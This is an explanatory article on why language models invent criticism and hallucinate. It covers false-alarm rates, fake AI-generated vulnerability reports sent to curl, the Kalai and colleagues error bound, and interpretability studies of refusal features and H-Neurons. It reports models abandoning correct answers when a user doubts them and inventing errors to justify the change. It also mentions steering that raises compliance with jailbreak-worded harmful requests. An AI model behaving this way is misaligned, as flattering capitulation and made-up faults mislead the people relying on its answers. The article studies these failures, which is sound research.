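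The errors behind that 58% accuracy are a form of invented criticism. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the altered reviews, but only 55% of the reviews it flagged were altered. If half the reviews in the test were altered, as the published scores imply, it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same accuracy, 57%, but it mostly missed altered reviews, catching 22% of them and flagging only about 8% of the unaltered ones. The two models seem to differ more in how readily they report errors than in how well they tell true claims from false ones.

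Length may explain part of the problem. The reviews average 27 sentences, and each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. If, for example, a model wrongly flagged 5% of true sentences and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, of 27-sentence reviews that contain no false claim. The same arithmetic applies to a contract, a long proof or a large program.

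Some unaltered reviews contain errors, but probably too few to change this result. Two experts read 1,161 real conference reviews and found that 20 (1.7%) misdescribed the paper. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17 of the 20 and only 0.3% of the rest. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged all 20, but also 22.1% of the rest, about 250 reviews. So some models can recognise false criticism with few false alarms, although 20 examples are too few to measure recall precisely.

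None of these figures measures how often models invent criticism when they write reviews. In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues created the false claims on purpose, and the 20 real errors came from human-written reviews. A model could be poor at spotting false claims in other reviews and still rarely make them in its own, or the reverse.

The same caution applies to a test in *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o turn strengths from human reviews into weaknesses, so "the paper is clearly written" became a complaint that the paper was unclear. Models then judged whether the paper had these fake weaknesses. The fake weaknesses closely resemble the ones Guttenbeil complained about, where models list a document's strengths again as flaws, except that here the researchers supplied the false criticism.

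Gao and colleagues scored each model by the average distance between its rating and the correct one, so lower scores are better. The large models averaged 1.41 on fake weaknesses and 3.36 on fake strengths, which were real criticisms turned into praise. Taken at face value, these scores mean the models were misled less by false criticism than by false praise, which would be evidence against a general bias toward finding fault.

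But the scores are hard to interpret. Eleven of the 21 models scored between 2.98 and 3.02 on fake strengths, which suggests they gave nearly the same rating every time without assessing each claim. An average distance also doesn't measure the share of false criticisms a model accepted. And a paper that one reviewer found clear may be unclear to another, so some of the fake weaknesses may be fair.

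### Reports of security flaws

Maintainers of open-source software receive security reports of invented flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, described one in a January 2024 blog post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The sender reported a buffer overflow in curl, a flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was detailed and well written, and the sender answered Stenberg's questions politely, but the flaw did not exist.

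In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all the year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

These numbers don't measure how often models invent vulnerabilities. Stenberg had to guess which reports came from AI, and he never saw cases where a model found nothing and its user sent no report. The reward also encouraged people to submit doubtful claims. If his two groups don't overlap, about three-quarters of the reports were neither obvious AI junk nor real vulnerabilities, so AI was not the only source of bad reports.

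Models have also found real flaws. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of suspected bugs he had found with AI-assisted tools, which led to about 50 fixes. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed 12 vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that more than 80 agents endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the same library. In March 2026 Mozilla and Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

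The main difference was that someone had checked the claims. Rogers is a specialist who could judge what his tools produced. Anthropic's reports to Mozilla came with small test cases, so engineers could trigger each fault themselves, just as anyone can check the complaint about `largest` by running it on the list 9, 4, 2. The people who reported invented flaws to curl left the checking to its maintainers.

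The models in the successful cases were also newer than those behind the early false reports, so better models may account for part of the difference. But the successes don't show that the false-alarm rate was low, because a count of confirmed vulnerabilities leaves out any false leads that people discarded before sending a report.

### When a model checks its own answer

A model can also invent faults in its own work. Suppose it correctly says that `largest` returns 9 for the list 9, 4, 2, and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The model might simply give way, apologising and changing its answer to 4 without naming a mistake. Or it might invent an error by saying it had overlooked that the loop starts at the second element. Both replies abandon a correct answer, and most experiments count them together.

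An early experiment came close to isolating invented errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, told them to "find problems with your answer", and then had them improve the answer based on those problems, without telling them whether the first answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, and GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

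These results put a lower limit on how many correct answers the models abandoned. If *a* is the accuracy before the review, *r* the share of correct answers that the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The second term cannot be negative, so *r* must be at least the fall in accuracy divided by *a*. GPT-3.5 therefore abandoned at least 49% of its correct answers to the common-sense questions, and GPT-4 abandoned at least 4% of its correct answers to the mathematics problems. The true shares are higher if the models also corrected some mistakes.

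In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, also from 2023, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati reported a similar weakness. They gave GPT-4 graph-colouring problems, in which no two connected points may have the same colour. A program can check a solution exactly, but GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. When it reviewed its own colourings, its results got worse, because it could reject a correct colouring and replace it with a wrong one.

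In other experiments, researchers challenge the model without asking it to find a fault. In *Are You Sure?*, another 2023 paper, Laban and colleagues challenged the answers of ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The 46% includes changes that corrected a mistake as well as changes that abandoned a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show how often a model justified the change by inventing an error.

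In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues had a simulated user contradict answers to mathematical and medical questions. Across versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of all cases and a wrong answer to a right one in another 43.5%. Because these totals include cases where the first answer was wrong, the models abandoned more than 14.7% of their correct answers. The user argued for a particular answer, so the study mainly tests whether models give in when a user disagrees.

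Models don't give way to every challenge. In a 2025 paper on how language models change their minds, Kumaran and colleagues gave models advice from another model and then let them answer again. The models were more likely to keep an answer when they could see it was their own, but they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. Because the advice came from another model, they may not have been trying to please a user when they changed their answers.

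## Why learning to predict text produces confident falsehoods

The chatbots in these experiments had all been through post-training, but some of their errors may have begun in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training corpus contained none. Pretraining aims to match the probabilities of text in general, and they show that a model that does this well must make certain kinds of error. A model could avoid errors by always abstaining or by repeating random passages from an error-free corpus, but then it would not match those probabilities.

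### From generating statements to classifying them

The argument starts with a set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements *V* and errors *E*. A base model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors. The training text contains only valid statements.

Kalai and colleagues then set up a yes-or-no test, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in training text. The other half consists of errors picked at random, all equally likely. Any language model can take this test: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, then

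err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output has a probability above the threshold and how often training text does.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes the classifier can make. One is accepting an error. Errors make up half of the test in equal shares, so each error is 1/(2|E|) of it. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates that error at more than twice its share of the test.

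The other mistake is to reject a valid statement because its probability is at or below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the training text. They are then 10% of the test, and the classifier gets them all wrong. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output is also at or below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because it includes at most |V| distinct valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the model again generates errors about twice as often as the classifier makes mistakes.

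In a small example with invented numbers, a model has learned from text that mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often. It has memorised 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1/100. It has no information about the other 20 people, so it spreads each person's 1/100 evenly over 365 dates, or 1/36,500 per date. There are 36,400 possible false statements, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The 20 birthdays that the model has not memorised fall just below this threshold, so the classifier wrongly rejects them. They are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The formula gives an error rate of at least 20% − 100/36,400, or about 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

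Spreading the probability evenly is the best prediction this model can make for those 20 people, so its training hasn't failed. But the program then picks one of the 365 equally likely dates and writes it out. The sentence looks just like one about a birthday the model has memorised, so a reader can't tell from it that the date was a guess.

The general version of the theorem covers responses to prompts. Its first correction term is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. The theorem applies to any method of estimating the probabilities of text, whether or not the model writes one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about their earlier theorem. Predicting each token well is mathematically the same goal as predicting whole documents well, although the limits of a particular network can still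 cause extra errors.

### Why the calibration term tends to be small

The theorem would mean little if δ were usually large. But keeping δ small is a weak requirement, since δ concerns a single threshold. Even a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

Pretraining also pushes δ toward zero. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Let *a* be the share of the model's output that is above the threshold and *b* the share of training text that is above it, so that δ = |a − b|. Now multiply every probability above the threshold by a number *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The loss changes by

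log(1 − a + sa) − b log s

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is *a* − *b*. If *a* and *b* differ, a slight change in *s* would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small for any model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, provided training gets close to a local optimum.

They support this with OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, though reinforcement learning later made its calibration worse. This evidence is indirect because, as Kalai and Vempala note, calibration on multiple-choice answers differs from calibration on the facts a model generates.

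### Facts that follow no pattern

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, because no rule connects a person to a date. Kalai and Vempala give another example, a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A reader who has not seen such a fact cannot work it out. But a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, which shows that 572 is less than 120,523, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong.

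For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how much the training data leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only member of their species in the catch. Turing's method estimates a 200/1,000, or 20%, chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. This works because any butterfly in the catch could have arrived last. A butterfly chosen at random would have been new compared with the other 999 only if it were the sole member of its species, and 20% of them are. Statisticians call the probability of seeing something new the missing mass.

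Kalai and colleagues apply this idea to training data. Their singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to a particular question. If 20% of the examples about birthdays are singletons, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up will be missing from the training data. For those, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

The theorem predicts errors about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The singletons are used only to estimate how common such people are. A model could remember every singleton perfectly and still make these errors.

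With *N* training examples, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 above it is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for luck in which examples the training data happens to include. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the bound is

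20% − 0.55% − 1.46% − δ ≈ 18% − δ

The allowance for luck greatly weakens the bound for small datasets. With one million examples, the bound falls to about 7.7% minus δ, and with 10,000 it is below zero and so gives no information.

For large datasets, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. With the same figures, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. This model also outputs "I don't know", but only as often as that answer appears in the training text. That may be rare, since people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday.

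Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem has a similar form but does not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. They use it to compare types of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. But even a paper that nobody cites usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' CVs. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, so calibration does not require a model to invent them. Models still invent references, so there must be another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store every title along with everything else it learns.

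### Other causes of error

The link to classification also covers questions that do have a pattern. If a model cannot represent the pattern, it will classify poorly and therefore generate errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Because it uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word, it must give the same probabilities for both prompts. If the prompts are equally common, at least half of its answers are wrong, however much text it was trained on.

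"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and gets the right count. R1's success suggests that V3's error comes from a weakness in the model rather than from missing information.

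Three other causes can add to the errors:

- Unfamiliar prompts. Some models go wrong when a user asks whether a pound of lead weighs more than a pound of feathers, perhaps because the training data seldom includes that question.
- Errors in the data. Real corpora contain mistakes and conspiracy theories, which base models can repeat. The theorem assumes error-free data, so real error rates may be higher than the bound.
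- Computational difficulty. If a model has to decrypt a message without the key, and the encryption is secure, it can do little better than guess. A calibrated model will then give a wrong decryption nearly every time, even though the prompt contains the whole encrypted message.

### Testing the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

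The direction of this result fits the theory, but its size is harder to interpret. When every fact is a singleton, the bound is close to 100% minus miscalibration, so a hallucination rate of 50% is possible only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but they treated the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly. Some of the errors came from a weakness of bigram models, which can join the first half of one true record to the second half of another. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less on the same kind of data.

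They also fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when more of the facts were repeated. The researchers tested the role of calibration by repeating some examples many times, which made the models overconfident about those examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced T5-small's hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

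Late repetition instead increased hallucinations in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate. Poorer calibration lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can still rise. The theorem therefore cannot predict whether a particular change in training will help.

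These models are tiny by current standards, and they were trained on simple, artificial facts. The test was also not fully independent of Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory. Miao and Kearns thank them for discussions, and the published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match Kalai and Vempala's initials and affiliations.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

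Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered questions using only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By their theorem, it would also have to be a badly calibrated model of text, because ordinary text contains far more than those answers.

Other researchers claim that nobody can eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base this claim on the theory of what computers can compute, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, extend it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. The results rest on different assumptions:

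| Source | Main assumptions | Is "I don't know" an error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | A calibrated base model and arbitrary facts | No | The error rate is at least about the singleton rate |
| Xu and colleagues | One correct output for every input, and no outside sources of information | Yes, unless it is the one correct output | For every model, there is some possible set of correct answers that it gets wrong infinitely often |
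| Mohsin and colleagues, on the halting problem | The model must answer yes or no | The model cannot say it | Every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Enough correct training data, from the same distribution as the questions | Yes, unless it is an acceptable output | The probability of error can be as small as desired |

Xu and colleagues use a method called diagonalization. List all the models in some family, list all the possible questions, and write down every model's answer to every question. Then choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

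| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list now makes at least one mistake. To make each model wrong on infinitely many questions, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of every model listed so far. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the method to models that output probabilities by making each model's most probable answer wrong on one question.

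The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers after the models are fixed, so that each model gets something wrong. It shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but that need not be the actual world. Xu and colleagues went further in an email quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, writing that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The diagonal argument alone does not prove this claim.

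They do give examples that don't depend on specially chosen answers. One task is to list every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so for large *n* no model that runs in a reasonable time can finish the list. Mohsin and colleagues use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. If a model answered wrongly for only a finite number of programs, someone could add a list of corrections and get a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. So a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong for infinitely many programs.

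This conclusion does not apply to a model that can decline to answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not cover models that get information from outside sources. Much of the dispute is therefore about what eliminating hallucination means. No system can answer every question correctly, but one that may leave questions unanswered can avoid false statements.

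Suzuki and colleagues object instead that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose a user types the number 0 with probability 1/2, the number 1 with probability 1/4, the number 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that fails on every number from 20 upward fails on infinitely many inputs, but the user will type one of them less than once in a million tries.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of error can be as low as anyone wants, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the training examples and returns an empty reply to anything else. The result holds in principle but is of little practical help, because the amount of data needed, which they acknowledge can be huge, grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible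 strings of 20 characters. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than diagonalization.

This is compatible with the singleton bound. As a dataset grows, a model sees more of the facts that people ask about, so the missing mass shrinks and the bound falls, though perhaps very slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once even as the dataset grows.

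### What the theorem implies about criticism

The general theorem covers any prompt, including a request to find the faults in a program. Kalai and colleagues do not discuss criticism, so this application is an inference. For a correct program, the valid responses would include "I find no error", and the erroneous responses would be plausible but false complaints. If a base model's probabilities separated valid reviews from false ones poorly, the theorem could set a minimum on how often the model writes false ones.

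That minimum may be zero for open-ended reviews. A question about a birthday has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones, but people can word a valid review in countless ways. To calculate the minimum, the theorem subtracts the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. For reviews, this ratio could easily exceed 1, which would make the minimum useless.

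The theorem also concerns the average error rate over all prompts, which can hide a high false-alarm rate. Suppose 90% of the programs people submit for review are faulty. A model that correctly identifies a fault in each of those, and invents one in every correct program, has an overall error rate of 10% but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The singleton bound is even less relevant to most invented criticism. Anyone can check in the code whether `largest` skips the first element of the list, so this is not an arbitrary fact. The bound applies better when a model calls a proof unoriginal because of a paper that doesn't exist, but Kalai and Vempala's point about references suggests that even then other causes are involved.

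Letter counting is a closer comparison, since the prompt contains everything the model needs. A model that cannot reliably follow a loop step by step will be poor at judging whether the loop is correct. The limits of computation are a less likely explanation for why models rejected so many of the short Python programs in Jin and Chen's experiment. Mohsin and colleagues point out that no program can answer "Will this loop terminate?", an ordinary question about code, in every case, but Jin and Chen's programs are easy to run and test.

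Unfamiliar prompts could also play a part. Kalai and Vempala mention the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation because the elves are made up. "List the errors in this program" is similar when the program has none, although a model can still reply that there are no errors. People who post code and ask what is wrong with it usually have a real problem, so the replies in training data probably name a fault most of the time. A base model that imitated those replies would tend to name a fault even in correct code. This is a conjecture that none of these papers tests.

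The theorem also cannot explain why a small change in the request can produce many more errors. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many correct MBPP programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. The theorem gives a minimum error rate for base models, averaged over many prompts, so it does not predict how changing the prompt will affect a model that has been through post-training.

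## What happens inside the network when a model makes something up

To learn what a network does when it makes something up, researchers record its internal activity, then change that activity and see whether the output changes. They need these experiments because the theorem about base models does not describe how any particular network works.

### Reading and altering internal activity

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which adds to them. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, for example from a person's name to the end of a question about that person. A feedforward network then processes each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into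 probabilities for the next token.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to rebuild each vector x from a few directions in a long list of possible ones:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are fixed vectors. The activations a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the text, and most of them are zero. Training minimises

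‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero activations)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it represents from the passages that activate it. One feature might be active only in text about sport, for example.

An active feature may have no effect on the reply. To test whether it does, researchers "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the vector x while the model runs, which changes x to x + αd. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers also need to try random directions, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

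### Declining unless the name is familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other, across all four types of name. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

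In a test of 100 questions about unknown names, steering with these features changed how often the chat version of the model declined to answer. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of the questions, while amplifying the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer than usual. The model normally declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the known-name feature was amplified. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

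The steering vector was about twice as long as the vector it was added to. Steering that strong shows that the feature can control refusals, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence about ordinary use by editing the model's weights so that no part of the network could write in the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far less often.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Certain attention heads copy facts about a name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was well known.

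Ferrando's team found the features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have reused a distinction the network had already learned in pretraining.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, diagrams of how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model responds to a particular prompt. When they asked about the sport played by "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the model apologised and did not name a sport. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

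The team then changed the features to test this explanation:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apologises | Amplify "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Amplify "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
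| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Amplify "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Declines |

The last row shows how the mechanism can cause a hallucination without any steering. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name was familiar enough to weakly activate the "known answer" features, although the model did not have the information it needed about his papers. This suppressed the default refusal, and the model named a famous paper from his field that other people had written.

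The third row did not fit the explanation, since amplifying the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and they conclude they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose to publish cases where their method gave a clear picture, so these examples cannot show how many hallucinations arise this way.

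Other evidence suggests that hallucinations don't all look alike inside a network. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations whose internal activity depends on the particular subject from those whose activity forms a distinct cluster. After training on examples from the distinct cluster, a Llama model declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of the subject-dependent kind. Karpathy's supposed paper looks more like the subject-dependent kind, because the model used real knowledge about him to make a plausible guess.

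### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong without ever declining to answer, 1,000 of each kind. This reduced the influence of chance when they compared the model's errors with its knowledge.

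GPT-4o then marked the words in each reply that contained the actual answer. For every neuron, the team calculated the size of its contribution to the layer's output at those words, relative to the size of the whole output:

contribution = ‖output from this neuron alone‖ / ‖total output of the layer‖

Researchers trained a classifier to predict from these neuron contributions whether an answer is a hallucination. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and training penalises the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They contribute more when the model gives a wrong answer than when it gives a right one or writes filler such as "The answer is".

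H-Neurons made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons in the six models. In a test on new trivia answers, half of which were hallucinated, they could be used to identify hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked fairly well on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, accuracy was above 86% in four of the models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

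Gao and colleagues suspected that these neurons reflect a wider tendency that they call over-compliance, in which a model satisfies a request at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3, which triples them. They then measured how often the models went along with four kinds of prompt:

- A false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers. Compliance meant answering without correcting the premise.
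- Misleading context, such as a passage with false information about Marie Curie. Compliance meant giving the answer in the passage.
- A sceptical user, who replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Compliance meant changing a correct answer to a wrong one.
- A harmful request with wording designed to get around safety training. Compliance meant giving harmful information.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, tripling the neurons' activity raised compliance by about five or six points on average. The rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, compliance with the sceptical user rose at first, then fell as the activity increased further.

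The test with misleading context doesn't clearly measure hallucination. The researchers told the models to answer from the passage, and *HalluLens* doesn't count it as hallucination when a model reports what a supplied document says, even if the document is wrong. The tests with false premises and sceptical users are closer to invented criticism. In the sceptical-user test, the model gave up a correct answer because a user expressed doubt, although the score doesn't record whether the model named a specific error.

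The H-Neurons seem to form during pretraining. Classifiers trained on chat models also detected hallucinations in the corresponding base models, and post-training changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This fits the argument that pretraining alone can produce hallucinations, but neurons whose activity predicts a base model's errors don't necessarily cause them.

### Doubts about the neurons

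Two later studies tested whether these neurons cause hallucination. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found almost no effect in three models. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that the neurons are markers of hallucination and that the causes are probably spread over many more neurons. It measured factual errors, so it doesn't rule out an effect on compliance.

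In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues published a more detailed re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and selected the neurons with a somewhat stricter procedure. On trivia questions, they selected nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons. The share that Gao's team reported for the same model works out to about 35.

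The neurons again detected hallucinations. In Gemma, the classifier scored a hallucinated answer higher than a correct one 81% of the time for trivia questions, 97% for biomedical questions and 63% for general web questions. Guessing would give 50%.

Changing the neurons' activity had small effects on the share of questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model and questions | Normal | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons, for comparison |
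|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-Neurons have a causal effect as a group, because switching them off lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and by more than switching off random neurons from the same layers. The evidence is weaker for trivia, where switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-Neurons. Doubling the H-Neurons also lowered accuracy in both models. Both changes may have lowered accuracy by harming the models' general abilities, which the team did not check.

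Switching off "hallucination neurons" made the models less accurate, but the accuracy scores alone can't show whether the models hallucinated less. The scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that stopped guessing would lose credit for guesses that would have been right.

The re-examination did not support the idea that these neurons are uniquely responsible for the behaviour. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier designed to use few neurons will pick one of them more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled versions of the same data gave sets that only partly overlapped. With another standard penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained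 among the top-ranked neurons. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

The finding most relevant to harsh criticism is that amplifying these neurons makes models go along with false premises and sceptical users. Cavus and colleagues studied two models from the same family and did not repeat the compliance tests, so the evidence for this finding still comes only from the original experiments.

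### Committing to a verdict

A wrong answer can also lead to further errors because of the order in which a model writes. Suppose a reply to a request for a code review begins with a verdict and continues with a rationale. By the rule for multiplying token probabilities, the probability of the whole reply is

P(verdict | request) × P(rationale | request, verdict)

Once the model has written "No, the code is wrong", it predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes those words. In ordinary text, a description of a fault usually follows such a sentence. The function `largest` has no fault, so any explanation of why it is wrong has to be false.

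The rationale can also hide how uncertain the verdict was. Suppose the model gives "Yes, the code is correct" a probability of 60% and "No" a probability of 40%. If the program picks at random with these probabilities, four replies in ten will start with "No". Each may go on to describe a specific fault in confident language, with no sign that the opposite verdict was more likely.

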